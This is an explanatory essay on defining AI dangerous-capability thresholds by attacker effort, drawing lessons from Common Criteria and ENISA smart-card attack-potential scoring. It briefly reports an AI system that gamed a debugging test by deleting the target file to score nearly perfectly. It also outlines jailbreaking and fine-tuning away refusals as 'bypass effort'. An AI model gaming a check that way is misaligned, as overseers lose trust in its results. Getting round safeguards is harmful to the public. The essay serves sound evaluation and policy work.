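# Defining dangerous-capability thresholds for AI by attacker effort: what security certification can teach

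## Why a capability threshold goes out of date

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer must apply stronger safeguards or restrictions. These abilities are mostly helping with biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. AI companies began to publish policies on such risks in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve policies were public, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers that refer to what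 a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

Developers test their models against dangerous-capability thresholds, but the results go out of date. A model that falls short of a threshold on release may reach it a year later as users find better prompts, programmers build better tools around the model, and computing gets cheaper. Security certification has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Laboratories grade smart cards, safes and payment terminals by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs to defeat them, and they have had to revise their grades as attackers' tools improved. An AI threshold could use the same kind of measure.

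### From threat to threshold

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer's policy typically calls for tighter protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and for safeguards that stop users of the deployed product from accessing the dangerous ability. If those measures are not ready, nine of the twelve policies that METR surveyed commit the company to hold back the release, and eight commit it to halt development. A developer can therefore expose the public to harm by missing a dangerous ability, or keep a useful model off the market by wrongly detecting one.

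*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from cybersecurity to show the steps in deciding whether a model crosses a capability threshold. An official has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and fears that it could help a software developer employed at a power station to attack the station's network. The developer can already program and has access to the network, so help with either would change little. But the developer doesn't know how to move from one machine to the next while running malicious code, so the threshold is based on that skill. The system crosses it if the code it writes spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. Evaluators can run the test against the security products that operators in the official's country use.

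Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, that reaching it should make the threat more likely, and that experts looking at the same results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want disputes about the wording settled before testing starts.

A developer could also base a threshold on something other than capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) discusses thresholds on the computing power behind a model and on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk is what ultimately matters, but estimates for rare catastrophes tend to range too widely to give a clear threshold, so capability serves as an imperfect stand-in for risk.

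The 10% rule doesn't specify how hard evaluators should try. Gekker and colleagues deliberately leave the number of runs and the limits on messages and tool use to the broader risk assessment, but these settings can determine the result.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Prompting takes the least effort. Evaluators can write clearer instructions, include worked examples, or ask the model to plan before answering. They can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs the model's code and returns the error messages. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, produces a modified copy that is better at the task or less likely to refuse it. Evaluators can also use more computing time, by letting the model reason for longer or try repeatedly and keeping the best attempt.

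Computing time matters more than it used to because reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published policies, points out that extra computing can often make these models more capable after training. It scored one developer's policy 25% for its description of how its tests account for such gains. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey contained a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities.

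In a hypothetical case, evaluators test a model in January against the 10% threshold for the power-station insider. They describe the network in a plain prompt and allow one attempt per run. The model succeeds in 4 runs out of 100, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards. Over the summer, hobbyists publish a free program that lets the model run its own code, read the errors and correct itself. In December the evaluators use that program to retest the model, whose weights have not changed, and it succeeds in 7 runs out of 100, still below the threshold. But a real insider would not give up after one failure. If the evaluators allowed three attempts per run and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%, which would put the model over the threshold. The increase would be smaller if the attempts tended to fail for the same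 reason.

This change was partly a correction and partly progress. Three attempts with January's plain prompt would already have given 1 − 0.96³, about 11.5%, so the January verdict was wrong when the evaluators reached it. The progress came from the free program, which appeared in July. A developer can guard against the error by testing harder before release, but even diligent testing in January could not have included that program.

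A successful evaluation proves that a model has an ability, but a failed one shows only that these evaluators, with these tools and this much time, did not bring it out. A report that a model is "below the threshold" therefore means little without a record of the effort behind it. The common remedy is a margin of safety, which Raman and colleagues recommend and which the EU code builds into its risk tiers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In the invented case, the margin looked generous because 4% is less than half of 10%. It lasted less than a year, and the developer could not have predicted that from the January figures.

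### What "attacker effort" can mean

For an AI model, "attacker effort" can refer to at least three different kinds of effort, and a figure in hours or dollars is of little use unless readers know which kind it measures.

Elicitation effort is the time, money and other resources needed to raise a model's performance to the dangerous level. In the invented case, it includes the weeks the hobbyists spent on their program and the computing bill for repeated attempts.

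Bypass effort is the work needed to get past the safeguards on a deployed model. Suppose the released model refuses to write malware, and the insider spends thirty hours rewording the request until a version works. That time was spent finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and didn't improve the model's skill.

Residual effort is what an attacker must still do to cause harm after the model has helped. For example, an insider at a plant who has working code must still get it onto a machine there without being noticed. Residual effort is likely to be a far larger share of the total effort in biology, because an attacker with a correct laboratory protocol still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

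The three kinds of effort can change independently. A better filter on the deployed model raises bypass effort without changing the other two. If a developer publishes the weights for download, bypass effort may shrink to a short fine-tuning run that removes the refusals, while the laboratory work stays as hard as before. Fine-tuning counts as elicitation effort if it teaches the model a skill and as bypass effort if it removes a refusal. When a developer tests a version of its model from before it added safeguards, it measures elicitation effort with bypass effort set to zero. This is a sensible way to judge what the model can do, but it doesn't show how well the finished product resists attack.

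Many thresholds refer to uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Residual effort is one half of that comparison. If a small group would need two years to complete an attack unaided and eight months with the model's help, the uplift is sixteen months. The size of the uplift depends on what "unaided" includes. OpenAI's policy, in the version that METR quoted in December 2025, compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Gekker and colleagues mention comparing it instead with whatever threat actors have now. Results from different years remain comparable under the 2021 baseline, but under a moving baseline a model's uplift shrinks as rival models improve, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous.

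### Scores, descriptions and budgets

Better tools can make a capability threshold out of date in two ways. A model that its developer found to be below the threshold may no longer be below it, and a new test corrects that finding. The threshold's definition may also no longer describe the danger its writers had in mind, and then someone has to write a new definition.

A benchmark score, such as 40% on a fixed set of hacking exercises, is exposed to both. Suppose experts chose 40% because models at that level, with the tools then available, seemed able to help a real attacker. If evaluators keep the old test conditions, a given model's score barely changes while its usefulness to attackers grows, so the 40% threshold becomes too lenient. If they update the conditions, the score rises, but nobody has established how dangerous a model scoring 40% is under the new ones. Scores can also rise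 for reasons unrelated to danger, since the exercises may appear in a model's training data or the model may find a shortcut. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that required an AI system to produce output identical to a certain file. The system deleted the file, produced no output, and received a nearly perfect score. Gekker and colleagues advise designers to estimate in advance how long a set of tests will remain useful.

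A threshold that describes an ability lasts longer than one tied to a particular test. "The model can help a person with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon" describes the harm, so the definition still applies when new tools change the verdict on a model. In its policy, as quoted by METR, Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. But that flexibility leaves the word "can" open to interpretation. Two evaluators could disagree about the same model because one reads it as "can when asked plainly" and the other as "can after six months of fine-tuning by specialists". The threshold therefore falls short of the requirement that experts should be able to agree whether a model has crossed it.

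An effort-pegged threshold specifies what the description leaves open. A model crosses it when a stated kind of attacker, within a stated budget, can use the model to get a stated dangerous result. In the power-station case, the threshold might be that two programmers without security training, given four weeks and $10,000 of computing, can get the model to produce code that spreads through the test network and does damage in at least 10% of runs. When the free program appears in July, reaching 10% takes less effort, so the model may now cross the threshold, even though the threshold means the same thing it did in January.

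A test result under a threshold defined by attacker effort goes out of date as quickly as one under a threshold that describes an ability, so the developer has to keep testing. What the threshold's terms mean in practice can also shift. $10,000 buys more computing each year, and a programmer without security training can do more with today's AI assistants than with those of 2021. This drift is useful if the threshold is meant to follow what real attackers can do, but it makes one year's models hard to compare with the next year's. For that comparison, the threshold would have to specify the tools and the amount of computing instead. Certification bodies have had to make this choice repeatedly.

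### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, firewalls and databases. Government agencies from twelve countries, including the US National Security Agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, contributed to the 2022 version. Licensed laboratories test the products, and national schemes issue the certificates. By August 2025, 36 countries belonged to the arrangement for recognizing one another's certificates, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. However, a certificate from a more demanding evaluation often counts abroad only at a lower level.

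A certificate states that a particular version of a product met a specific set of security requirements under specific methods of evaluation. Common Criteria (2022) warns users that a certificate may mean nothing outside those bounds, and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the newest edition of the standard's general part, repeats the warning. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page also states that a certificate is not a warranty.

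The useful part of the standard for AI is how it grades resistance to attack. It defines attack potential as a ["measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability"]. The evaluator takes the role of an attacker with Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High attack potential and tries to break the product, and the certificate reflects the strongest attacker the product withstood. For example, a certificate for a family of Samsung smart-card chips, listed in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, was issued in May 2024 and expires in May 2029. Its entry includes the code AVA_VAN.5, which stands for resistance to an attacker with High attack potential. The general method turns effort into points, and *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, interprets that method for smart cards. Among the kinds of effort that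 matter for AI, bypass effort is the closest to attack potential, which measures what it takes to defeat a product's protections.

A product can pass with known weaknesses. Under the methodology of Common Criteria (2022), a product evaluated for the Moderate grade fails if any attacker short of High could exploit a flaw in it. If the evaluator comes across a flaw that only a High attacker could exploit, the product passes and the evaluation report lists the flaw as a "residual vulnerability". Some certified products therefore come with a list of attacks that work but require too much effort for weaker attackers, and better tools reduce that effort. For products that combine several certified parts, the methodology has evaluators re-examine publicly known weaknesses if a new technology has made them much easier to exploit.

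Since June 2019, certificates have moved to an archive after five years unless the vendor obtains an extension. In October of that year, the United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates, though it still recognizes those of other members. Its National Cyber Security Centre considered evaluating individual products less and less relevant to a wider effort that also depends on good design and a quick response to new threats.

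## Smart cards: how an attack is turned into points

A smart card contains a small chip that protects secrets, such as the key that proves a bank card is genuine. Passports and SIM cards use similar chips. An attacker can buy or steal a card and take it to a workbench, so the laboratories that test these chips expect some attacks to succeed. They convert the effort behind each successful attack into points, and the product passes if its easiest known attack scores high enough.

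The current version of the EU's scoring method dates from February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made it binding for certifications begun on or after 29 December 2025. Chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certification bodies developed the method together over many years. Merle, speaking for that group in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, gives two reasons why smart cards need their own scoring table: attack techniques change very quickly, and a powerful attack is not necessarily a costly one.

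### The six factors

Evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, number of chips and equipment it requires, and for any specially unlocked chips they used. ENISA defines a proficient attacker as someone who can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones. "Multiple expert" means experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

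Points for knowledge depend on how closely the developer guards the information the attacker needs. For example, the developer shares restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals have access to "critical+" information. The number of chips matters because an attack may destroy some of them or succeed only occasionally. Points for equipment depend mainly on its purchase price. Standard tools cost up to €10,000, specialized ones up to €200,000 and bespoke ones more. If an attack needs several kinds of expertise, knowledge or equipment, evaluators normally count only the highest level of each.

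Evaluators score the attack once for identification, which means devising it for the first time, and once for exploitation, which means repeating it on another copy of the product with the instructions already available.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | over four months | 6 | 10 |
| | over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | under one week | 2 | 4 |
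| | under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| | expert | 5 | 4 |
| | proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | layman | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | critical+ | 9 | not practical |
| | critical | 6 | 5 |
| | sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | public | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product | over 100 chips | 3 | 6 |
| | under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | under 30 | 1 | 2 |
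| | under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| | bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | specialized | 3 | 4 |
| | standard | 1 | 2 |
| | none | 0 | 0 |
| Open samples | critical | 9 | – |
| | sensitive | 5 | – |
| | restricted | 2 | – |
| | public or not required | 0 | – |

The sum of both columns gives the strongest kind of attacker that the product resists.

| Total points | Strongest attacker resisted |
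|---|---|
| 31 and above | High |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 0–15 | no rating |

### Devising an attack and repeating it

The general Common Criteria method gives each factor a single value for the whole attack. Smart-card evaluators separate the two phases because banks and other users of certificates need to know how much effort an attack will take once someone has posted the instructions online. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) explains that both phases matter because a high initial cost deters attackers with small budgets, and a high cost of repetition stops the attack from spreading to many cards.

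Identification ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. For exploitation, ENISA assumes that a different attacker has the complete script. In a laser attack, for instance, the first attacker may need weeks to find the right spot on the chip and the right moment to fire, but the second can read both in the script. Secret design information that the first attacker needed earns no further points in exploitation, because the script already contains whatever matters from it. ENISA calls this assumption a worst case and admits that it does not always hold, since rival criminal groups may not share their methods.

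Time, chips and equipment earn more points in exploitation than in identification. Instructions can't replace them, and an attacker needs them again for each new card or batch of cards. A similar split exists in AI misuse, where one person may spend weeks finding a jailbreak that thousands of others can then copy.

ENISA adds the two subtotals because a complete attack includes both phases. The total does not show which phase took more effort. An attack with 22 points for identification and 4 for exploitation has the same total as one with 13 for each, but the first is much more likely to spread once its script is public.

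In the extreme case, every card contains the same secret master key. Once the first attacker extracts it, the script includes the key and nobody has to attack a second card, so exploitation adds no points. To reach High, the product would then need 31 points from identification alone. Without open samples or extra points for a chip's protective packaging, the maximum for identification is 6 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 7 = 32. A product with an extractable master key will therefore almost always fall short of High.

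### A key extracted for 26 points

*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) scores an attack that extracts a complete encryption key from a secure chip by statistical analysis. In such attacks, the attacker records the chip's power consumption while it encrypts many messages. For each possible value of one byte of the key, the attacker predicts how the consumption should vary, then checks which prediction best matches the recordings. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker compares 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates, compared with up to 2¹²⁸ attempts that guessing the whole key at once could take.

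| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under one month: 3 | under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | critical: 6 | public: 0 |
| Access | under 10 chips: 0 | under 10 chips: 0 |
| Equipment | specialized: 3 | specialized: 4 |
| Subtotal | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26, so the product resists attackers with Moderate attack potential but fails an evaluation for High, which requires 31. It could still qualify for Moderate, which is useful because CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smart-card platforms, covers that level as well as High.

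The example also shows how much the score depends on circumstances outside the chip. If the critical design information became public, the attack would lose 6 points and the product would drop to 20, which is Basic. If the extracted key were a master key shared by all cards, only the 17 identification points would remain, which is also Basic. To reach 31, the developer could add countermeasures that slow the attack. Extending identification to over a month would add 2 points, and extending exploitation from under a day to between a week and a month would add 3.

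### Estimating effort beyond the laboratory's own

Real attackers may have years, but testing a new chip for the High level takes a laboratory about three person-months. For a product built on a chip that already has a certificate, ENISA expects one to three person-months. The score has to reflect the attacker's time, so evaluators often carry out part of an attack and estimate the rest. For example, they recover a few bytes of a key and work out how long the remaining bytes would take. They usually estimate the exploitation phase too.

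Suppose a laboratory can record 100,000 power measurements a day, and its analysis indicates that extracting the full key would take 15 million. The attack would last 150 days, which puts it in the rating table's row for attacks longer than four months, even though nobody ran it for that long. ENISA allows this only if measurements or analysis show how the time scales, and does not accept intuition or a lucky success as evidence. If the developer disputes a well-founded estimate, the laboratory has to do extra tests, which must not replace tests of other attacks.

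Evaluators also have to discount their own advantages. A laboratory that has tested similar chips may have procedures that outsiders lack, so ENISA wants the score to reflect how difficult the attack would be for an outsider.

Evaluators call an attack "not practical" if it would take too long to be useful. A single factor rated "not practical" gives the product a High rating, whatever the other factors add up to. The time limit depends on what the attacker could do with the result. If a bank disables a card's individual key within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is not practical. If the card contains a key for the whole system, an attack may be useful even after a year. Where evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time issuers take to replace a generation of cards.

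An attack can also be impractical because it needs too many chips. For identification, the limit is the lower of 2,000 chips and n/(1 + (log n)²), where n is the number of products the maker expects to build. For exploitation, it is the lower of 500 chips and n/(1 + (log n)³). If the maker expects to build 20,000 products, the limits are 1,025 chips for identification and 248 for exploitation.

### Open samples

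An open sample is an unlocked copy of the product that the developer gives to the evaluators to speed up their work. It can run the evaluators' own test software and may have some protections switched off. Evaluators may also receive samples whose key or PIN they already know, so they can quickly check whether an attack is recovering the right value.

An open sample helps evaluators prepare an attack with light. They have to find the right location, moment, beam width and energy, and an ordinary chip may disable itself when it detects an attack. With an open sample, they can search for weak spots without losing chips, and then attack the real product.

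A real attacker would not normally have such a sample, so evaluators calculate the score twice. They estimate what the attack would take without the open sample, and they score the attack they actually carried out, adding points for how closely the developer guards the sample. The final score is normally the lower of the two.

In a hypothetical case, the other parts of an attack are worth 20 points. With an open sample of the "sensitive" grade, the evaluators find a weak spot within a week, which adds 2 points for time and 5 for the sample, for a total of 27. Without the sample, they estimate that the search would take over four months and 50 chips, which would add 6 and 2 points, for a total of 28. The attack's score is the lower total, 27.

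Taking the lower total makes sense because an attacker could steal an open sample or get one from an insider. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they are not. Evaluators make one exception. If the attack is not practical without the sample, the sample is not publicly available, and the developer formally declares that users can't access the unlocked function on products in the field, they disregard the result with the sample and treat the attack as not practical. The developer must also analyse whether an attacker could instead use a similar product on the market that has fewer protections.

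The same double calculation would suit an AI developer that tests a model without its safeguards.

### Whether the points can be added

A total of 26 combines time, expertise, secret information and equipment, which don't obviously belong on one scale. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the general method, states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjustment for different technologies. It adds that the factors are not independent and can partly substitute for one another, as when expertise or better equipment saves time.

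The smart-card points are easiest to defend as rough orders of magnitude. In identification, raising the time needed from under a day to under a week adds one point, and so does raising it from under a week to under a month, although each limit is several times longer than the one before. Equipment gains two points when its price passes €10,000 and two more when it passes €200,000. Adding points on this scale is similar to multiplying the time or money an attack takes.

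But extra time cannot always make up for a lack of expertise. An expert who needs less than an hour and a layman who needs over a month both earn 5 points in identification for time and expertise, yet many attacks that take an expert an hour are beyond a layman altogether. ENISA does not rely entirely on the sum, and under its guidance an attack with bespoke equipment should lead to a rating of at least Moderate.

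The choice of official table can also decide whether a product passes. Thiebeauld's attack fails the product under the smart-card table. Under the general method, the attack would earn 4 points for taking up to a month, 6 for needing an expert, 11 for critical information and 4 for specialized equipment. That totals 25 even with no points for access, which is enough for the product to pass at the High level.

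Experts set the points by agreement, so neither result is simply a mistake. Merle describes the smart-card table as the product of years of use, and its makers checked it against standard attacks to establish reference points. A score is therefore meaningful mainly to people who share those reference points. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (2020) applied the method to quantum key distribution, which uses light to share encryption keys, and had to adapt both the points and the severity scale. A points system for AI would need its own table and agreed examples.

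The smart-card table already handles software attacks poorly. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs an expert group at an industry standards body, complains in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that evaluators use the method in places it was never meant for, because few accepted alternatives exist. O'Donoghue gives the example of an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that combined four software flaws, each of which alone earned 6 to 8 points for identification. If evaluators score the chain as one attack, they count one expert and one set of standard equipment only once, so identification earns at most 12 points if the attacker needs no secret information. That gives little credit for finding four flaws and making them work together. Scoring the flaws separately can instead overstate the difficulty, because, according to Common Criteria, weaknesses that look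 hard to exploit one by one may be easier to exploit in combination.

Small differences near the boundary between levels can change a product's rating. If identification and exploitation each take 32 days instead of 29, the total rises by 4 points, enough to take a product's score from 27 to 31 and its rating from Moderate to High. Under the general method, the table is a guide, and evaluators should consider intermediate values near a boundary. This makes the jumps between levels smaller, but a single point can still decide whether a product passes.

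Under Common Criteria, a product's security requirements may also specify the attacker factor by factor, for instance as an expert with specialized equipment, instead of using a points total. An AI threshold based on attacker effort could likewise state the attacker's skill and budget separately. This would be easier to interpret than a total, but it would not settle how to treat an attacker with more skill and less money than the threshold specifies.

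Many of the points depend on judgement, such as whether adapting a published attack takes an expert or only a proficient attacker. The laboratory has to justify each value in its evaluation report, so that the developer can challenge it before certification. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. The developer knows the product best and may spot real errors, but it also benefits from every extra point. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong, adds that the developer chooses the laboratory, which puts commercial pressure on the laboratory's judgements. The certification body reviews the evidence and can order more tests. Outsiders can't repeat that check, because the full evaluation report, including the points and the arguments for them, is confidential.

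## Smart cards: how the scoring keeps up with better tools

In Thiebeauld's example from 2015, extracting a chip's encryption key scored 26 points. That score reflects the tools, prices and published knowledge of the time. The chip's design doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but oscilloscopes get cheaper, researchers publish their methods and companies sell ready-made equipment for attacking chips. The same attack therefore scores fewer points over time. The smart-card method accounts for this mainly by reclassifying tools and skills, and much less by changing the points.

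### The same points for different tools

Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) gives the same points for each class of equipment as ENISA's 2025 version. The only addition in the 2025 version is a point for attacks that need several similar sets of specialized equipment. The boundaries between ratings are also the same, with High still starting at 31. But some tools are now in a lower class.

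| Tool | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Focused ion beam | bespoke | low-end: specialized; high-end: bespoke |
| Scanning electron microscope | bespoke | low-end: specialized; high-end: bespoke |
| Atomic force microscope | bespoke | bespoke |
| PCs linked over the internet | bespoke | specialized |
| High-end digital oscilloscope | specialized | specialized |
| High-end graphics card | not listed | standard |

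A focused ion beam cuts and reconnects wires inside a chip with a stream of charged atoms. A scanning electron microscope shows structures too small for an ordinary microscope. If an attack needs a low-end model of either in both the identification and exploitation phases, and nothing more expensive, it now scores two points less in each phase. A product that passed at the High level because such an attack scored 31 to 34 points would now fail with 27 to 30, although neither the product nor the attack had changed.

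ENISA has not updated all of its text to match. Its definition of bespoke equipment still gives focused ion beams and scanning electron microscopes as examples, without separating cheap models from expensive ones. An evaluator who relied on the definition instead of the tool list could award four points too many.

Computing power is also rated lower than it was. In 2013, a network of PCs was in the same class as an ion beam. ENISA now classes hundreds of linked PCs as specialized equipment and a high-end graphics card as standard equipment, like an ordinary PC.

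Other changes between the two versions raised scores. An open sample of the "critical" grade added 6 points in 2013 and adds 9 now, and the figure for the "sensitive" grade rose from 4 to 5. An attack using a critical open sample that scores 23 points on everything else would have totaled 29 in 2013, which is Moderate. Today it would total 32, which is High, provided that the estimate without the sample is at least as high. The 2013 version already included a warning that open samples could make a product fail because of an attack that was unrealistic without them. A new row for attacks lasting over four months also raises the maximum for time from 13 points to 16 across both phases.

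A chip that scores 31 today therefore generally has to withstand better tools than one that scored 31 in 2013, though not for every kind of attack. The experts who maintain the method chose to keep the scoring in line with what real attackers can obtain, even though this makes scores from different years harder to compare.

### Price bands

In 2013, Common Criteria described specialized equipment as the expensive kind that universities own. It listed price, age and availability as factors for evaluators to consider but gave no figures, so a tool normally changed class when the experts revised the list. ENISA's version sorts tools into price bands, with limits at €10,000 and €200,000. The price can be for a new or refurbished tool, and evaluators should also consider how easily an attacker could get it and find someone to operate it.

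The bands allow a tool to move down a class without a new version of the method. Suppose an attack needs a €15,000 oscilloscope, and the price falls by 10% a year. After four years the oscilloscope costs about €9,800 and counts as standard, so the attack's score falls by four points.

But the price bands are wide. A tool could fall in price from €190,000 to €11,000 and stay in the same class, so the score would not reflect the 17-fold drop. Yet a small price cut near €10,000 or €200,000 can change a product's rating.

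The bands are also based on the price of buying a tool, which is a poor guide to what an attacker pays to rent one. Under the 2013 rule, a rented tool earned the same points as a purchased one. ENISA now lets evaluators reconsider whether a tool is bespoke if attackers can rent it, and it counts cloud and online services as equipment, but it sets no rental prices for the classes. If a university rents out a €300,000 ion beam for €200 an hour, the evaluator has to judge whether the machine is still bespoke. The same problem would arise with AI computing, which attackers can also rent by the hour.

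### From new invention to routine attack

Attacks also get easier when someone writes down how to do them. Common Criteria's 2013 definition of an expert referred to what a person knew, such as the techniques and tools for defining new attacks. ENISA's definition depends more on what instructions exist. An attacker who works from a newly published paper or patent still counts as an expert, because papers leave a lot to work out. Once a company sells equipment for the attack, with a manual that explains how to adjust it, the attacker only needs to be proficient, which lowers the identification score by three points.

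ENISA allows exceptions in both directions. A published procedure may be so complex that it still takes an expert, and an ion beam needs an expert operator even for a simple, well-known attack. But an attack that differs only slightly from a published procedure may still be rated as needing only a proficient attacker.

A separate rule covers mature attacks, which are so established that the effort of inventing them no longer earns points. Suppose a laboratory spends three months inventing a laser technique on one chip and then needs two weeks to apply it to another. At first, the second chip's score includes the three months, which earn 5 points for time. Once the certification body declares the technique mature, only the two weeks count, and they earn 3 points. The score also no longer includes points for the expertise needed to invent the technique.

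The 2013 version already included the rule and relied on certification bodies to coordinate their decisions across countries. Under the EU scheme, the certification body still decides when an attack is mature, and the scheme then harmonizes the date. Neither version specifies how many years or successful uses make an attack mature, so the decision is a matter of judgement.

Elicitation methods for AI models could mature in the same way. In the invented case of the power-station insider, hobbyists spent weeks writing the program that improved the model's results, but everyone after them only had to download it. If a threshold still included those weeks, it would overstate the effort later attackers need.

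### The attack catalogue and its authors

Falling prices and published procedures lower an attack's score only if the laboratory considers it. ENISA's method therefore includes a catalogue of attacks that evaluators must at least consider for every product. They choose which of these attacks to carry out, in agreement with the certification body, and ENISA encourages them to look for others.

The catalogue has not always kept up. The 2013 version described its collection as the state of the art at the end of 2005, although one chapter had since been reorganized and another added. The current catalogue includes attacks based on machine learning and attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit how processors work ahead on instructions they may not need, but it describes them only in outline. Certification bodies keep the details and the scored examples private, so outsiders can't check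 how far a typical attack's score has fallen.

The experts behind the method belong to a group run by Eurosmart, an industry association. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes the group as industry-led. Its members come from certification bodies, laboratories, developers and end users, and its director works for the chip maker STMicroelectronics. Chip makers are useful members because they usually know the market for sophisticated tools and who can buy them. But they benefit when a tool stays in a high class, since their products then score better. Certification bodies and end users have reasons to resist keeping it there, and in the EU public authorities have to approve the result.

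### The 26-point attack after its tools go on sale

Re-scoring Thiebeauld's example shows how these rules combine. Suppose a company starts selling a complete set of measuring equipment and software for less than €10,000, with a manual that covers this type of attack. The equipment now counts as standard, a proficient attacker can do the work, and identification takes less than a week instead of less than a month. The chip has not changed, and its developer guards the design information as closely as before.

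| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 → 2 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 → 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
| Subtotal | 17 → 11 | 9 → 7 |

The total falls from 26 to 18, and the rating drops two levels, from Moderate to Basic, skipping Enhanced-Basic. Cheaper equipment alone would have lowered the total to 22, and the lower expertise alone would have lowered it to 23, either of which is too low for a Moderate rating. The time saved is worth only one point, so it would not have changed the rating by itself.

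Six of the remaining 18 points come from the secrecy of the design information. If that information leaked too, the total would be 12, which is too low for any rating. Each rule takes off only a few points, but a score can fall quickly because a commercial attack tool often reduces the cost, skill and time needed all at once.

### How long a revision takes

Changes to the catalogue, the definitions or the tool list require a new version, and in the EU a new version requires a change in the law. ENISA's current version dates from February 2025 and is based on a text by the expert group dated February 2024. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which represents the member states' authorities, endorsed it on 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) was open for international comment from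 4 August to 3 October. The Commission adopted the final regulation on 8 December, and it took effect on 29 December 2025.

The whole process took about 22 months, even though ENISA listed only a few changes, including clearer rules on access to the most closely guarded information and a reference to a new document on products built from certified parts. The previous version dated from August 2023 and became binding on 27 February 2025, the same month ENISA produced its successor. In October 2024, Eurosmart's *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), state-of-the-art documents* (2024) had already asked the EU for a faster and more flexible way to update such documents.

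The delay does less harm than these dates suggest, because evaluators can keep much of the scoring up to date without a revision. They can apply today's prices to the existing bands, treat an attack as easier once a manual is available, and test attacks missing from the catalogue. An AI developer could do something similar by fixing the attacker's budget in its policy and letting evaluators use whatever tools that budget buys on the day of the test.

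### Certificates already issued

New reassessments must also use the new version, but evaluations already under way on 29 December 2025 could continue with the old one. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a certificate can last up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees. The certificate database sec-certs lists two French smart-card certificates that began in March and June 2026 and expire five years later. If an evaluation started just before the deadline, a certificate valid until 2031 could be based on a scoring method from 2023.

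During those years, the company that holds the certificate must watch for new vulnerabilities. When it learns of one, it analyses the effect on its product and, where applicable, calculates the attack potential. If the attack takes more effort than the certified level covers, the flaw counts as residual and the certificate can remain valid, but the company must keep monitoring the flaw. If the attack takes less effort, the company must propose a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy exists, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

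Under this arrangement, the company with the most to lose from a low score does the first calculation. It has to send a report only if it concludes that the flaw probably affects the certificate, although the certification body can ask for all relevant information. Certification bodies also monitor the products they have certified, and national authorities must sample at least 4% of certificates each year. If the sampling were random and stayed at that minimum, about 18% of certificates would be sampled at least once in five years. Authorities choose by risk, so a product with known problems should have a higher chance of being sampled.

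A gradual fall in tool prices is harder to catch than a new vulnerability, because there is no single event to report. The EU scheme deals with it through reassessment, in which a laboratory tests an unchanged product against current threats. The company can request one, for instance when the certificate has less than nine months left, and the certification body can start a review for other justified reasons. National authorities can also ask for a reassessment when they sample a certificate, but the regulation doesn't require one at fixed intervals.

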